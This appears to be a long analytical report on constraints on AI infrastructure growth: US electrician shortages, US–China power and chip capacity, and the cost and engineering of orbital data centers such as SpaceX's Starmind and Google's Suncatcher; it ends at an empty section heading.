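The best-documented count comes from the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where the electrical contractor, Rosendin, peaked at about 1,800 craft workers (Bernstein 2026, *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration*). Two other main contractors employ the pipefitters and the general construction crews. The campus should reach 1.5 GW in December 2027. Companies told JLARC, which audits state programs for Virginia's legislature, that a single data center building has about 1,500 workers of all trades on site at the peak.

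A power plant needs a different mix of trades. The gas plant at Homer City, Pennsylvania, planned for up to 4.4 GW, had nearly 1,300 workers in May 2026 (Washington Examiner's *How 1,800 local tradespeople are powering Pennsylvania’s ultimate energy and data innovation*). By September it had more than 1,800, and the owner expected about 2,000 by the end of the year (Homer City Generation's *Homer City Energy Campus Workforce Grows to More Than 1,800 Workers* (2026)). Probably only a few hundred of them are electricians. Groves, Gentile and Li's *Electric Utility Workforce Development and Decarbonization* (2022), a study for EPRI, found that electricians work a little over 10% of the skilled hours at a combined-cycle plant and pipefitters more than 15%. On power lines, electricians' share is nearly 30%.

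### Counting the shortage

The United States had 821,000 electricians in 2025, with median pay of $63,190, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Line workers earned a median of $95,320. The bureau expects the number of electricians to grow by 75,900, or 9%, by 2035. It also expects about 72,700 openings a year, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. ABC Money's *The Real AI Shortage Isn’t Engineers—It’s Electricians* (2026) makes the common mistake of treating an earlier projection of annual openings, 81,000, as jobs that will go unfilled.

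According to figures in Fortune (2026) from JLL, a property firm that does business with data-center owners, about 39% of electricians are 45 or older, and the skilled trades lose five workers to retirement for every two who enter. If that ratio held for electricians, their number would be shrinking, but the BLS expects it to grow. The Texas Tribune estimates that roughly 20,000 electricians leave the trade each year, or 2.4% of the workforce.

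Most estimates of the shortfall come from organizations that would benefit from more workers or more public money for training. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade association, publishes a yearly hiring figure, which the recruiting-software company Classet repeats. ABC Money reports McKinsey's estimate. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* models the labor that AI would need. OpenAI described its own needs in a letter from its global affairs chief to the White House science office (Lehane 2025).

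| Estimate from | Extra workers needed | Who they are | Interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associated Builders and Contractors | 349,000 in 2026; 456,000 in 2027 | All US construction | Its members hire these workers |
| McKinsey, via ABC Money | 130,000 by 2030 | Electricians | Sells advice to builders and utilities |
| CSIS | 63,000–140,000 by 2030 | Skilled trades, for AI only | Proposes a federal training consortium |
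| Groves and colleagues | 82,000 by 2030, with no new climate policy | 20 trades, mostly for power projects | Utilities fund EPRI |
| OpenAI | 20% of today's skilled workforce over five years | Trades such as specialized electricians and mechanics | Was asking for federal training money |

The trade association had earlier forecast a need for 499,000 workers in 2026, so its estimate fell by 30% in a year. OpenAI's claim is the hardest to accept, because a fifth of all electricians would be 164,000 people, far more than it could employ to build the 10 GW it had committed to. The claim is plausible only if it refers to a narrow group of specialists or to much larger plans.

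Groves and colleagues also found that boilermakers, ironworkers and millwrights (who install heavy machinery) were more likely to run short than electricians and pipefitters. Their estimate of supply counts only the best-paid quarter of each trade, so it probably overstates the shortages.

In a 2026 survey by two industry groups, 58% of construction firms said data centers were increasing competition for workers, and 36% said data centers made jobs harder to fill, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*.

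### Why training is slow

An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four or five years, with about 2,000 hours of paid work a year plus classes in theory, safety and the electrical code. Someone who starts in early 2027 will finish in 2031 or 2032. Most states then require a test and a license, and a license from one state may not count in another. Since late 2025, Texas has made it easier for electricians from Iowa, Alabama and Arkansas to transfer their licenses.

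Apprentices work under a licensed electrician, and many states cap how many each electrician may supervise, sometimes at one. Even a one-to-one cap would allow substantial growth. A union branch with 500 licensed members could train 500 apprentices at once, and about 100 would finish each year, increasing the licensed membership by a fifth annually before retirements. CSIS thinks a shortage of instructors is the tighter limit. An electrician with data-center experience can earn $80,000 to $120,000 in the field, while teaching jobs often pay $50,000 to $70,000. A training center with the right high-voltage or cooling equipment costs $5 million to $10 million.

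Apprentices are useful long before they qualify, though. Scotty Wristen, who runs an electrical firm in Abilene, told The Texas Tribune that new recruits make costly small mistakes for four or five months and then mostly stop. A large site has plenty of repetitive work for people at that stage. Live, high-voltage and final testing work has to wait for a licensed electrician.

### What 20 GW a year would take

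Suppose the United States built 20 GW of data centers a year, about the pace that Wood Mackenzie forecasts, along with 20 GW of gas plants to supply them. CSIS estimates that each megawatt of data center takes 1,800 hours of electricians' work, or 0.9 person-years. The Abilene project appears to need more. If Rosendin's crew there averaged half its peak size over the 3.4 years from July 2024 to December 2027, it would put in about 3,060 person-years for 1.5 GW, or roughly 2 per megawatt, though some of those workers are helpers rather than electricians. For gas plants, CSIS estimates 6 person-years per megawatt across all trades, and electricians would do about a tenth of that work.

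| Electricians needed each year | At CSIS's rate | At Abilene's rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 GW of data centers | 18,000 | 40,000 |
| 20 GW of gas plants | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 52,000 |
| Share of today's electricians | 3.7% | 6.3% |

Some of these people already work on data centers. If the current pace is about 6 GW a year, the increase would take another 21,000 to 36,000 electricians, equal to three to five years of the growth the BLS projects for the whole trade. That would be a serious strain but not a hard limit, because the country could delay other construction.

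The strain is much worse locally. Texas has about 71,000 electricians, and Rosendin alone expects to employ more than 4,000 craft workers in West Texas. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana should bring 5,000 construction jobs, but the local branch of the electricians' union has 500 members, according to IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*. The labor-data firm Chmura found that a data center would have enough candidates in most trades at normal demand, but that the supply of electricians and pipefitters would come under heavy pressure at a peak of 750 workers.

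Doubling American peak supply in four years during a takeoff would mean adding 186 GW a year. At CSIS's figure of 6 person-years per megawatt, building the power plants alone would occupy 1.1 million people. Groves and colleagues estimated that the country had about 820,000 highly skilled industrial tradespeople in 2020, across all 20 trades they studied.

### What higher pay can buy

Wristen, a local electrician, lost five workers to the Abilene data center. He pays $20 an hour, and the site pays $35 plus overtime and living expenses. Another local electrician told CNBC that data centers pay at least three times what he can offer, according to Under30CEO's *Construction Labor Shortage Deepens as Data Centers Outbid Locals*. Overtime could explain the larger gap. Someone who works 60 hours a week at $35, with time and a half after 40, earns $2,450, about three times the $800 that Wristen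 pays for 40 hours.

AI companies can easily afford to pay electricians more. If a gigawatt takes 2,000 person-years of electrical work at $150,000 each, including benefits and overtime, the total is $300 million. Doubling that pay would cost another $300 million, the same as delaying the computers by 11 days.

Higher pay moves more electricians between employers than it brings into the trade. Groves and colleagues cite typical estimates that a 10% raise increases the supply of American labor by only 2 to 3%. At that rate, electricians' pay would have to rise by about 9 to 22% nationwide to attract the extra 21,000 to 36,000. Other employers would bear most of that cost. Gene Lantrip, an Abilene builder, told The Texas Tribune that his houses now take two months longer to finish.

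A shortage of workers may already be delaying some AI sites. Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed the completion of some of OpenAI's data centers from 2027 to 2028, partly because of labor shortages, though Oracle told Fortune (2026) that its projects were on schedule.

### Training, travel and immigration

Google has pledged $15 million to an apprenticeship program that the electricians' union runs with contractors. The goal is 30,000 new apprentices by 2030, according to ABC Money. That comes to $500 each, so contractors will still pay nearly all the cost of training, mostly as wages. Meta is putting trainees on data-center sites through a $115 million academy with Associated Builders and Contractors. Unions are expanding their training too. Some report that their apprentice classes have doubled in size (Fortune, 2026), and an electrical program in Virginia grew from 300 to 500 apprentices,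 according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' summary of JLARC's findings. Most of these apprentices will qualify after 2030, but they add labor from their first year.

Traveling crews help much sooner. Rosendin brought in workers from 37 states, and Microsoft employs electricians who commute 75 miles or move temporarily. Travel spreads a local shortage across the country, which works as long as the large projects don't all peak at the same time. Homer City's owner says 95% of its directly hired craft workers are local, but it counts anyone sent by a local union hall as local, and that could include travelers.

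CSIS recommends immigration as the quicker way to ease the shortage, with short courses to help foreign-trained workers get American licenses. But immigration policy has been becoming more restrictive, and some contractors blame enforcement for part of their shortage.

### Building modules in factories

A module is a steel frame or container that arrives with its switchgear, backup system and wiring already installed and tested. Rosendin's subsidiary in McKinney, Texas, built 60% of Abilene's electrical infrastructure in modules. Bernstein reports that this dramatically reduced the labor needed on site, but the article gives no figure and quotes only Rosendin's president.

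If factory assembly halved the site hours for 60% of the electrical work, total electrical hours at the site would fall by 30%. The Abilene rate in the table already includes any hours saved this way, so other builders could gain more from modules than Abilene's builders still can. The factory needs workers too, but it can hire where labor is available, train people for one task, and keep them busy between projects. Crews at the site still have to set the modules in place, run cable between them, and test the whole system. Modules also can't leave the factory until their breakers and transformers arrive.

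### AI guidance and robots

AI could help less experienced workers read drawings, look up code requirements or check a photograph of a finished panel. In the best-known study of this kind of help, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that AI suggestions raised the output of customer-support agents by about 15%, and of the least experienced by about twice that. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with apprentice electricians, and in their work a wrong answer can kill someone. States license people by hours of experience, so better guidance wouldn't shorten an apprenticeship unless the rules changed.

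Construction robots already do a few narrow jobs on real sites. Hilti's Jaibot drills ceiling holes for the anchors that hold trays and pipes, using positions from the building's digital model. Dusty Robotics sells a machine that prints the floor plan onto the concrete, so crews don't have to measure and mark it. Built Robotics makes machines that drive piles for solar farms, and the power company AES has a robot that lifts solar panels into place. Power line crews use remote-controlled arms to hold live wires, and crews in China use robots to attach connections to live local lines. Under30CEO mentions robots that handle some of the hardest steps in pipefitting.

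People still do most of the electrical work inside a data center. They bend conduit around obstacles, pull stiff cable through crowded trays, strip it, crimp on connectors and tighten each one to the right torque. A loose connection can overheat months later. Cables flex unpredictably, and the worker often reaches the terminals from an awkward position. Finding a fault is even harder, because the worker has to decide what to test next.

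If marking, drilling and carrying materials take a fifth of an electrician's hours, robots that did all of it would let the same crew build 25% more. To double the crew's output, robots would have to do the work that fills half of its hours, including many of the cable connections. Robots will probably make those connections first in module factories, where every unit has its terminals in the same place.

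## China and the United States: who can build electricity for AI faster

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about twice what Germany has in total, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, its most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). This tenfold gap is not enough to conclude, as many people do, that China will win the race to build advanced AI. Over half of the capacity China added is solar, which generates little electricity for its capacity, and AI needs chips as well as power.

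### What the new plants can produce

Headline totals for power capacity count nameplate capacity, the most a plant can produce. Wind and solar made up 47% of China's generating capacity in 2025 but only 22% of its electricity output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Chinese solar produces around 13% of its maximum output on average, about half the rate of large American solar farms. Much of it is on rooftops in cloudy provinces, and grid operators switch some of it off when the lines are full.

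The numbers in brackets are rough estimates of average output in gigawatts. They assume capacity factors of 13% for solar, 22% for wind and 47% for coal and gas plants in China, and 25% for solar, 34% for wind and 50% for gas plants in the United States. The 47% is about the average for Chinese coal and gas plants in 2025.

| | China, 2025 | US, 2025 | US, planned for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
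| Solar | 315 GW (41) | 27 GW (7) | 43 GW (11) |
| Wind | 119 GW (26) | 5–6 GW (2) | 12 GW (4) |
| Coal and gas | 93 GW (44) | About 5 GW (2) | 6 GW (3) |
| Hydro, nuclear and other | 16 GW (7) | Little | Little |
| Batteries | 62 GW, not in the total | 15 GW (0) | 24 GW (0) |
| Total | 543 GW (118) | 53 GW (11) | 86 GW (18) |

The conversion cuts China's total by almost four fifths but barely changes the ratio between the two countries, because the American total falls by a similar proportion. More than a quarter of the American additions were batteries, which don't generate electricity.

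China's solar construction has since slowed. The country installed about 124 GW of solar in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), compared with 253 GW in the same months of 2025. Developers had rushed to finish projects before June 2025, when new solar farms lost their guaranteed prices. China's total generating capacity still grew by about 270 GW in the first ten months of 2026, to 4,160 GW, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). Solar and wind accounted for about 195 GW of that growth, and most of the rest was probably coal, gas and hydropower.

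The two countries differ most in how fast they add plants that can run at any hour. UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity* reports a federal forecast that American fossil and nuclear capacity will grow by a net 11.6 GW by August 2029, an eighth of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2025 alone. The forecast may be too low, because developers are planning more gas plants. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, found that planned gas plants would produce about as much energy as planned wind and solar.

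### How much of China's capacity is spare

China generated 10,600 TWh in 2025, about 880 TWh a month, according to the industry report in Zhitong Finance's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026). Figures in UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas capacity in 2027* imply that the United States generated about 390 TWh a month from January to August 2026. China's output grew by 488 TWh in 2025. Data centers drawing a steady 10 GW would use 88 TWh a year, which is about 18% of that growth but nearly all the yearly output expected from the plants that opened in the United States in 2025.

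David Fishman, who studies China's power sector, told Fortune that the country's reserve margin, its capacity beyond peak demand, had never fallen below 80–100%. American grids typically keep about 15%. Fishman's figure must count nameplate capacity, including solar panels that produce nothing after dark. China's peak demand in 2025 was 1,508 GW. The country had about 1,490 GW of coal and gas plants and 560 GW of hydropower, nuclear and other non-fossil plants, excluding wind and solar. If 92% of the coal and gas capacity and 50–60% of the other 560 GW were available at the peak, these plants would have exceeded peak demand by about 9 to 13%, before counting batteries.

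China's official power plan for 2026–2030 is consistent with that estimate. It puts the country's "supply adequacy" below 1.1 in 2025 and sets a binding target of more than 1.1 for 2030. The plan doesn't define the term, but it probably means dependable capacity divided by peak demand.

China may therefore have no more spare capacity than the United States at the hours of highest demand. Its main reserve is coal and gas plants that sit idle for much of the year. Running them at 60% of capacity instead of 47% would add nearly 200 GW on average, more than six times what the world's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025, but would also burn far more coal. New data centers would still have to cut their use at the peak or wait for new plants, which China is building much faster than the United States.

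### Power lines and factories

China added about 40,000 km a year of alternating-current lines at 220 kilovolts and above from 2021 through 2025. American companies completed well under 1,600 km a year of lines at 345 kilovolts and above in 2023 and 2024. The different voltage cutoffs explain only a little of the gap. China's lines could carry 340 GW from its western provinces to the east in 2025, and China plans to raise that to more than 420 GW by 2030. The planned increase is nearly as large as Texas's record electricity demand.

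Each new line needs transformers. The capacity of China's high-voltage substations grew by about 1,140 GVA in the same five years, or 228 GVA a year, and domestic factories made nearly all of the equipment. Johns Hopkins engineers Yao and Dvorkin forecast US demand for transformers and power electronics of every size at 254 GVA in 2026.

The Chinese shares below are approximate. The American battery figure is from an industry report described in The Vanguard USA's *SEIA* (2026).

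| Equipment | China | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solar panels | Over 80% of world capacity, which exceeds 1,000 GW a year | 55 GW a year, mostly from imported cells |
| Battery cells | About 80% of world output | 92 GWh a year of capacity, up 50% |
| Large transformers | Supplies nearly all its own | Imports most of them, with waits of two to three years |
| Large gas turbines | Own designs at an early stage | GE Vernova plans 24 GW in 2028 |

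### Why China builds faster

Chinese electricity use grew 6.6% a year from 2021 to 2025, or 38% over five years, while American demand had been nearly flat for two decades. Because demand grows steadily, a Chinese transformer maker can add a production line and expect to keep it busy. Much of China's speed comes from experience that American companies had no reason to acquire.

The state also orders equipment before customers need it. The government's 2026–2030 plan raises total capacity from 3,890 to 5,400 GW. Wang Yongli, a professor at North China Electric Power University, describes the aim as building power "moderately ahead" of demand (Wang 2026). The plan also requires officials to choose sites for computing and power projects together and encourages direct lines from wind and solar farms to data centers.

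China's state-owned grid companies can accept low returns. The three largest made 155 billion yuan of profit on 4.95 trillion yuan of revenue in 2025, a margin of about 3%. National spending on the grid reached 640 billion yuan, roughly $90 billion. American investors usually want their money back within three to five years, Fishman said, but power projects can take a decade to build and pay off.

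Building early is also wasteful. The average Chinese power plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, according to WAM's *China's installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). That is a third of the time, and 214 hours less than a year earlier. The plan allows for losing about 10% of potential wind and solar output. Chinese customers and state companies pay for the unused equipment, but if AI demand rose suddenly, much of the supply would already be built.

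### The claim that electricity decides the race

*AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a tour of Chinese AI sites by Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China. "Everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given," Ma wrote. Fishman said that China sees AI data centers as a convenient way to use up its oversupply of electricity. Jensen Huang and Elon Musk have also contrasted China's abundant power with the supply in the United States.

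The argument is more persuasive over a period of several years. AI will need tens and then hundreds of gigawatts. China can supply the first tens of gigawatts from ordinary growth in its power supply, without taking power from other customers, while American developers compete for turbines and grid connections. According to the argument, China can also learn to make better chips in a few years, but the United States would need a decade or more to rebuild its grid and the factories that supply it. The country with more power would therefore end up with more computing.

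Some of the travelers' evidence is less reliable. Roytburg's article says that rooftop solar in one Chinese province matches India's entire electricity supply. All of China's wind and solar plants produced 2,300 TWh in 2025, only a little more than India generates, so one province's rooftop solar must generate far less.

### Why spare electricity doesn't yet become computing

Epoch AI says that China has too few AI chips and that the ones it makes are worse. Unlimited power wouldn't solve either problem. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin puts Chinese chips one to two generations behind the best Western ones and describes China's AI construction as a fraction of America's. Washington had allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that none had been sold by about spring 2026. Beijing also requires Chinese companies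 to get approval before buying H200s.

If a generation lasts two years and efficiency improves 40% a year, chips one to two generations behind use two to four times as much energy for the same work. Based on published figures, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses about 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's NVL72, a ratio at the low end of that range. The CloudMatrix 384 performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second and draws roughly 560 kW, or 1.9 kW per quadrillion. The NVL72 performs about 180 quadrillion and draws up to about 145 kW, or 0.8 kW per quadrillion.

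The table compares two sites, each with as much computing power as 1 GW of Nvidia servers provides. The Chinese electricity price is an assumption for an inland province with cheap power.

| | Nvidia systems in the US | Huawei systems in China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI chips | 500,000 | 1.6 million |
| Server power | 1 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Site power, with cooling and losses | 1.3 GW | 3.0 GW |
| Electricity per year | 11.4 TWh | 26.4 TWh |
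| Price per kilowatt-hour | 8 cents | 5 cents |
| Yearly bill | $0.9 billion | $1.3 billion |

The Chinese site pays about $400 million more a year for electricity, which is 4% of the $10 billion the American site's hardware loses in value each year. If the Chinese site paid 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the two bills would be equal. It also needs another 1.7 GW of supply, but China added about that much coal and gas capacity every week in 2025. Cheap, plentiful power can therefore make up for almost all of the inefficiency of the Chinese site's chips.

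Extra electricity can't make up for the number of chips China needs. A Chinese site needs more than three times as many chips as the 1 GW American site it would match. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. At that rate, making enough chips to match one 1 GW American site would take more than two and a half years. Newer Chinese chips will each do more computation, but Nvidia's are improving too.

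Graylin doubts that computing power decides the race either. He estimates that Chinese models have narrowed the gap with the best American ones from 12–14 months to two or three, despite export controls and much less construction. If he is right, a large American lead in chips has produced only a small lead in models. A takeoff could change that, because companies with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers.

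### What a long takeoff would change

In a takeoff lasting a year or two, each country would mostly use the chips and factories it already had, which favors the United States. Over five or ten years, China could build more chip factories, perhaps with AI doing much of the engineering, and power would matter more.

The plants that China added in 2025 could produce about 118 GW on average, and growth in ordinary demand would take about 56 GW of that. If chips were no longer scarce, the remaining 60 GW or so could run as much computing as 27 GW in the United States, even with Chinese chips still using 2.3 times as much energy for the same computing. The American plants planned for 2026 would produce 18 GW for all customers, not counting whatever companies build off the grid. This comparison ignores peak demand and slightly overstates China's advantage, because 2025 was a record year for solar.

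China would also have a head start in an industrial expansion like the one Binder models. Doubling energy output in four years takes growth of 19% a year. China's 2025 additions could raise its generation by about 10% a year if all the added electricity were used, while the additions planned in the United States for 2026 would raise US generation by about 3.5%. China also installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, according to Graylin. American factories could grow faster from their lower base once robots did the work, but they would first have to produce equipment that the country now imports.

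Much of that equipment, or its materials, comes from China. American solar factories depend on a supply chain that China dominates, and Chinese companies make nearly all of the cathode material for the most common type of grid battery. In October 2025 China announced limits on exports of some lithium batteries and battery materials, then suspended the limits a month later in a trade truce. Gas turbines are also vulnerable to Chinese export controls, because the ceramic coating on their hottest blades usually contains yttrium. China supplies almost all of the world's yttrium and has required licenses to export it since April 2025.

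## Data centers in orbit

Some American companies want to avoid the shortages of turbines, grid connections and land by putting AI computers in space. On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, gave SpaceX permission to launch up to one million data center satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpaceX calls the system Starmind and hasn't launched any of the satellites yet.

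### The case for orbit

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so its solar panels face the sun almost all the time. Sunlight above the atmosphere carries 1,361 watts per square meter, about a third more than strong sun on the ground. A panel lit 98% of the time would produce about five times as much energy in a year as a sun-tracking panel in West Texas. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives a figure of up to eight times, compared with a fixed panel at mid-latitudes.

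A data center in orbit needs few batteries and no gas, grid connection, land or cooling water. It also avoids growing local opposition. Voters in ten states backed limits on data centers on November 3, 2026, as Saxena (2026) reports in *As Electorate Rejects Terrestrial Data Centers, Satellite Industry Considers Space Compute*. SpaceX argues in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed with the FCC, that reusable rockets could add computing capacity in orbit faster than builders can add it on the ground.

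Half of the satellites in SpaceX's example layout would not get constant sunlight, because they would fly in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and spend up to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

### The size of 1 GW in orbit

Solar cells that convert 22% of sunlight and cover 90% of a panel yield about 270 watts per square meter, so generating 1 GW takes 3.7 square kilometers of panels. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory also allows for conversion losses, aging cells and the satellites' own equipment, and estimates 5.6 square kilometers for 1 GW of computing hardware.

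Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which a satellite can lose only by radiating it. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, each square meter of radiator at absolute temperature T gives off

q = εησT⁴

Here σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, ε is how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator (0.9), and η is the share of its view that is open to space (0.85). At 350 kelvin, or 77°C, q is 651 watts per square meter, so 1 GW needs 1.5 square kilometers of radiating surface. Radiators also absorb heat from the sun and Earth, and Turyshev allows 2.5 square kilometers. Panels that radiate from both faces would cover half that area.

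Raising a radiator's temperature by 10%, from 350 to 385 kelvin (77°C to 112°C), cuts the area it needs by about a third. But heat flows only from hot to cold, so the chips have to be hotter than the radiators, and even 77°C leaves them little margin before they overheat. Each Starmind satellite has 110 square meters of double-sided radiator (Szondy 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). At the satellite's average load of 175 kilowatts, the radiator would have to be at about 80°C even if it absorbed no outside heat. The peak load of 250 kilowatts would require about 113°C, so SpaceX needs either unusually heat-tolerant electronics or short peaks.

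Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg of satellite per kilowatt of computing hardware. At 40 kg per kilowatt, satellites for 1 GW would weigh 40,000 tonnes, about seven times as much as 10,000 Starlink internet satellites of the current 575 kg design. Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing, should carry about 150 tonnes per flight, so launching 1 GW would take 267 flights.

Cooling is probably a smaller obstacle than critics often suggest, but the mass estimate depends on radiators that nobody has deployed at this scale. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that new carbon-fiber panels could shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, compared with about 13 for the International Space Station's radiators. With the station's technology, the radiators alone would weigh 77,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

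### The launch price that matches power on the ground

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering a kilowatt of servers on the ground costs about $910 a year, including cooling and losses. If a satellite lasts five years, launching it costs as much as five years of ground power when the price per kilogram is

910 × 5 ÷ 40 = $114

The table repeats the calculation for lighter and heavier satellites, and for a company paying triple for its electricity.

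| Satellite mass per kilowatt | Ground power at 8 cents | Ground power at 24 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 kg, like a current Starlink | $228 per kg | $683 per kg |
| 40 kg | $114 per kg | $342 per kg |
| 59 kg | $77 per kg | $232 per kg |

These prices leave no money to build the satellites, though an orbital site also saves the cost of a building and its cooling plant. Counting all of these costs, Forethought estimates that a 1 GW data center would cost $37.6 billion over five years on the grid. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Each total includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware, and the two cheaper orbital cases assume lighter equipment. At $250, orbit costs $10.6 billion more than the grid, which equals the value that hardware would lose by sitting idle on the ground for nearly 13 months.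 Orbit at that price would make sense only for a company facing a longer wait.

Launch now costs at least $1,500 per kilogram, or $60 billion for 1 GW. Other estimates at today's prices vary widely. The consultancy BCG puts the premium for orbit at 2.5 to 3 times, while Bain, another consultancy, puts it at about 50% per kilowatt. In July 2026, a cost model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, described by TechTarget, put 1 GW at $51.1 billion in orbit and $15.9 billion on the ground. His ground figure is too low to include the chips. Adding Forethought's $25.6 billion for chips to both figures lowers the ratio of orbital to ground cost from 3.2 to 1.8, so some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the estimates include.

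Forethought expects Starship launches to cost SpaceX $228 per kilogram if it reuses only the lower stage, $93 if both stages fly ten times, and $51 if they fly 25 times. Other companies would pay more. At a 75% margin, the highest estimate for SpaceX that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, SpaceX would charge $372 per kilogram when its own cost is $93. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could therefore find data centers in orbit worthwhile well before its competitors do.

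### Google's Project Suncatcher

In Google's design, 81 satellites fly within a 1 km radius, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. They fly this close because a laser beam spreads as it travels, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the square of the distance. Commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second over long distances, and Google wants its links to carry about 10,000. In a laboratory test, off-the-shelf parts sent 800 gigabits per second in each direction across a short gap. Simulations suggested that the satellites could hold formation with little propellant.

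Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tested a Trillium TPU, one of Google's AI chips, in a proton beam. Behind shielding, a chip in this orbit should absorb about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The memory first showed irregularities at 2,000 rads, and a chip kept working up to the highest dose tested, 15,000 rads, so lasting damage looks manageable.

Temporary errors are harder to deal with in training. The chip made about one undetected calculation error per 17 rads, or nine a year in orbit. A chip answering one query a second would make one error in more than three million answers. A training job on 10,000 chips would have one error every six minutes. The Google team leaves the effect on training for later study.

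At the team's threshold of $200 per kilogram, launch would cost about $810 a year per kilowatt, within the $570 to $3,000 that American data centers pay for power. That assumes Starlink's ratio of about 20 kg per kilowatt, while Turyshev's estimate suggests about 40 kg for a data center. The team also assumes that prices keep falling 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. Starting from $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tonnes launched, reaching $200 takes almost ten doublings, or 370,000 more tonnes. They think this could happen by about 2035 if Starship averages 180 flights a year. But 370,000 tonnes is the mass of roughly 9 GW of orbital data centers at 40 kg per kilowatt, so someone has to pay for launches on that scale before the price is low enough to justify them.

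### What has flown by December 2026

The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and trained a small AI model on it, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Google launched its first test satellite on October 1, 2026, with four TPUs that can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down. The satellite's panels supply about one kilowatt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*. A 1 GW data center needs a million times as much power. Google plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test laser links.

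Starcloud has asked for permission to fly 80,000 satellites, according to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*. Orbital, another startup, plans its first launch for April 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Orbital unveils plan to trial space datacentres*. Elon Musk expects the first SpaceX system built on Nvidia's chips to launch in the last quarter of 2027.

SpaceX's license is much less demanding. Live Trading News' *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* reports that the license requires one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the million-satellite constellation by 2035 and all of it by November 2040. At 175 kilowatts per satellite, the full constellation would run 175 GW of computing hardware, nearly six times what the world's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025.

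### Repair, bandwidth and debris

Technicians can replace a failed chip on the ground but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that satellites would lose about 9% of their computing each year, which leaves 62% after five years. Ground sites lose chips too, but the replacements use the same power and cooling equipment. In orbit, the panels and radiators launched for a dead chip are wasted, so Forethought adds about 38% to everything except the chips. It considers the failure rate very uncertain.

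Satellites also last only about five years, and their solar arrays burn up with them. Owners would want newer chips by then anyway, but they would have to launch a new power supply with each generation. A ground site can install several generations of chips in a building that lasts 20 years.

Distance adds little delay when satellites answer users, since a signal crossing half the planet between satellites takes less than a tenth of a second. The bandwidth a satellite needs to the ground depends on the work it does. Turyshev calculates that a 1 MW satellite running at half load with a steady 10 gigabits per second can exchange 9 gigabytes for each kilowatt-hour it uses. If a chatbot's answer is 5 kilobytes and takes 0.3 watt-hours, the satellite needs only 17 megabytes per kilowatt-hour. Text is therefore well within the limit, but video or large datasets might not be.

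Training models in orbit is harder than running them, because one Starmind satellite would hold about as many chips as a single rack, so a large training run would need fast links among thousands of satellites. Forethought expects orbital data centers to only run trained models at first. For smaller jobs, *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a single long satellite that avoids the need for links between satellites. Each of its panels combines solar cells, chips and a radiator, and copper links connect neighboring panels.

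Debris is the most serious objection to a constellation this large. About 14,000 active satellites were orbiting Earth in early 2026, according to Scientific American, and Starmind would add 70 times as many. Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the license. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, and that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites was inactive in orbit.

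That record comes mostly from lower orbits, where air drag pulls a dead satellite down within years. In SpaceX's example layout, every satellite flies between 686 and 1,002 km, where a dead one could stay for decades or centuries. If 1% of a million satellites failed before SpaceX could remove them, there would be 10,000 more uncontrolled objects in orbit. The FCC postponed its decision on how SpaceX will dispose of satellites above 600 km, which includes every satellite in the example layout.

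### The limits that replace the grid

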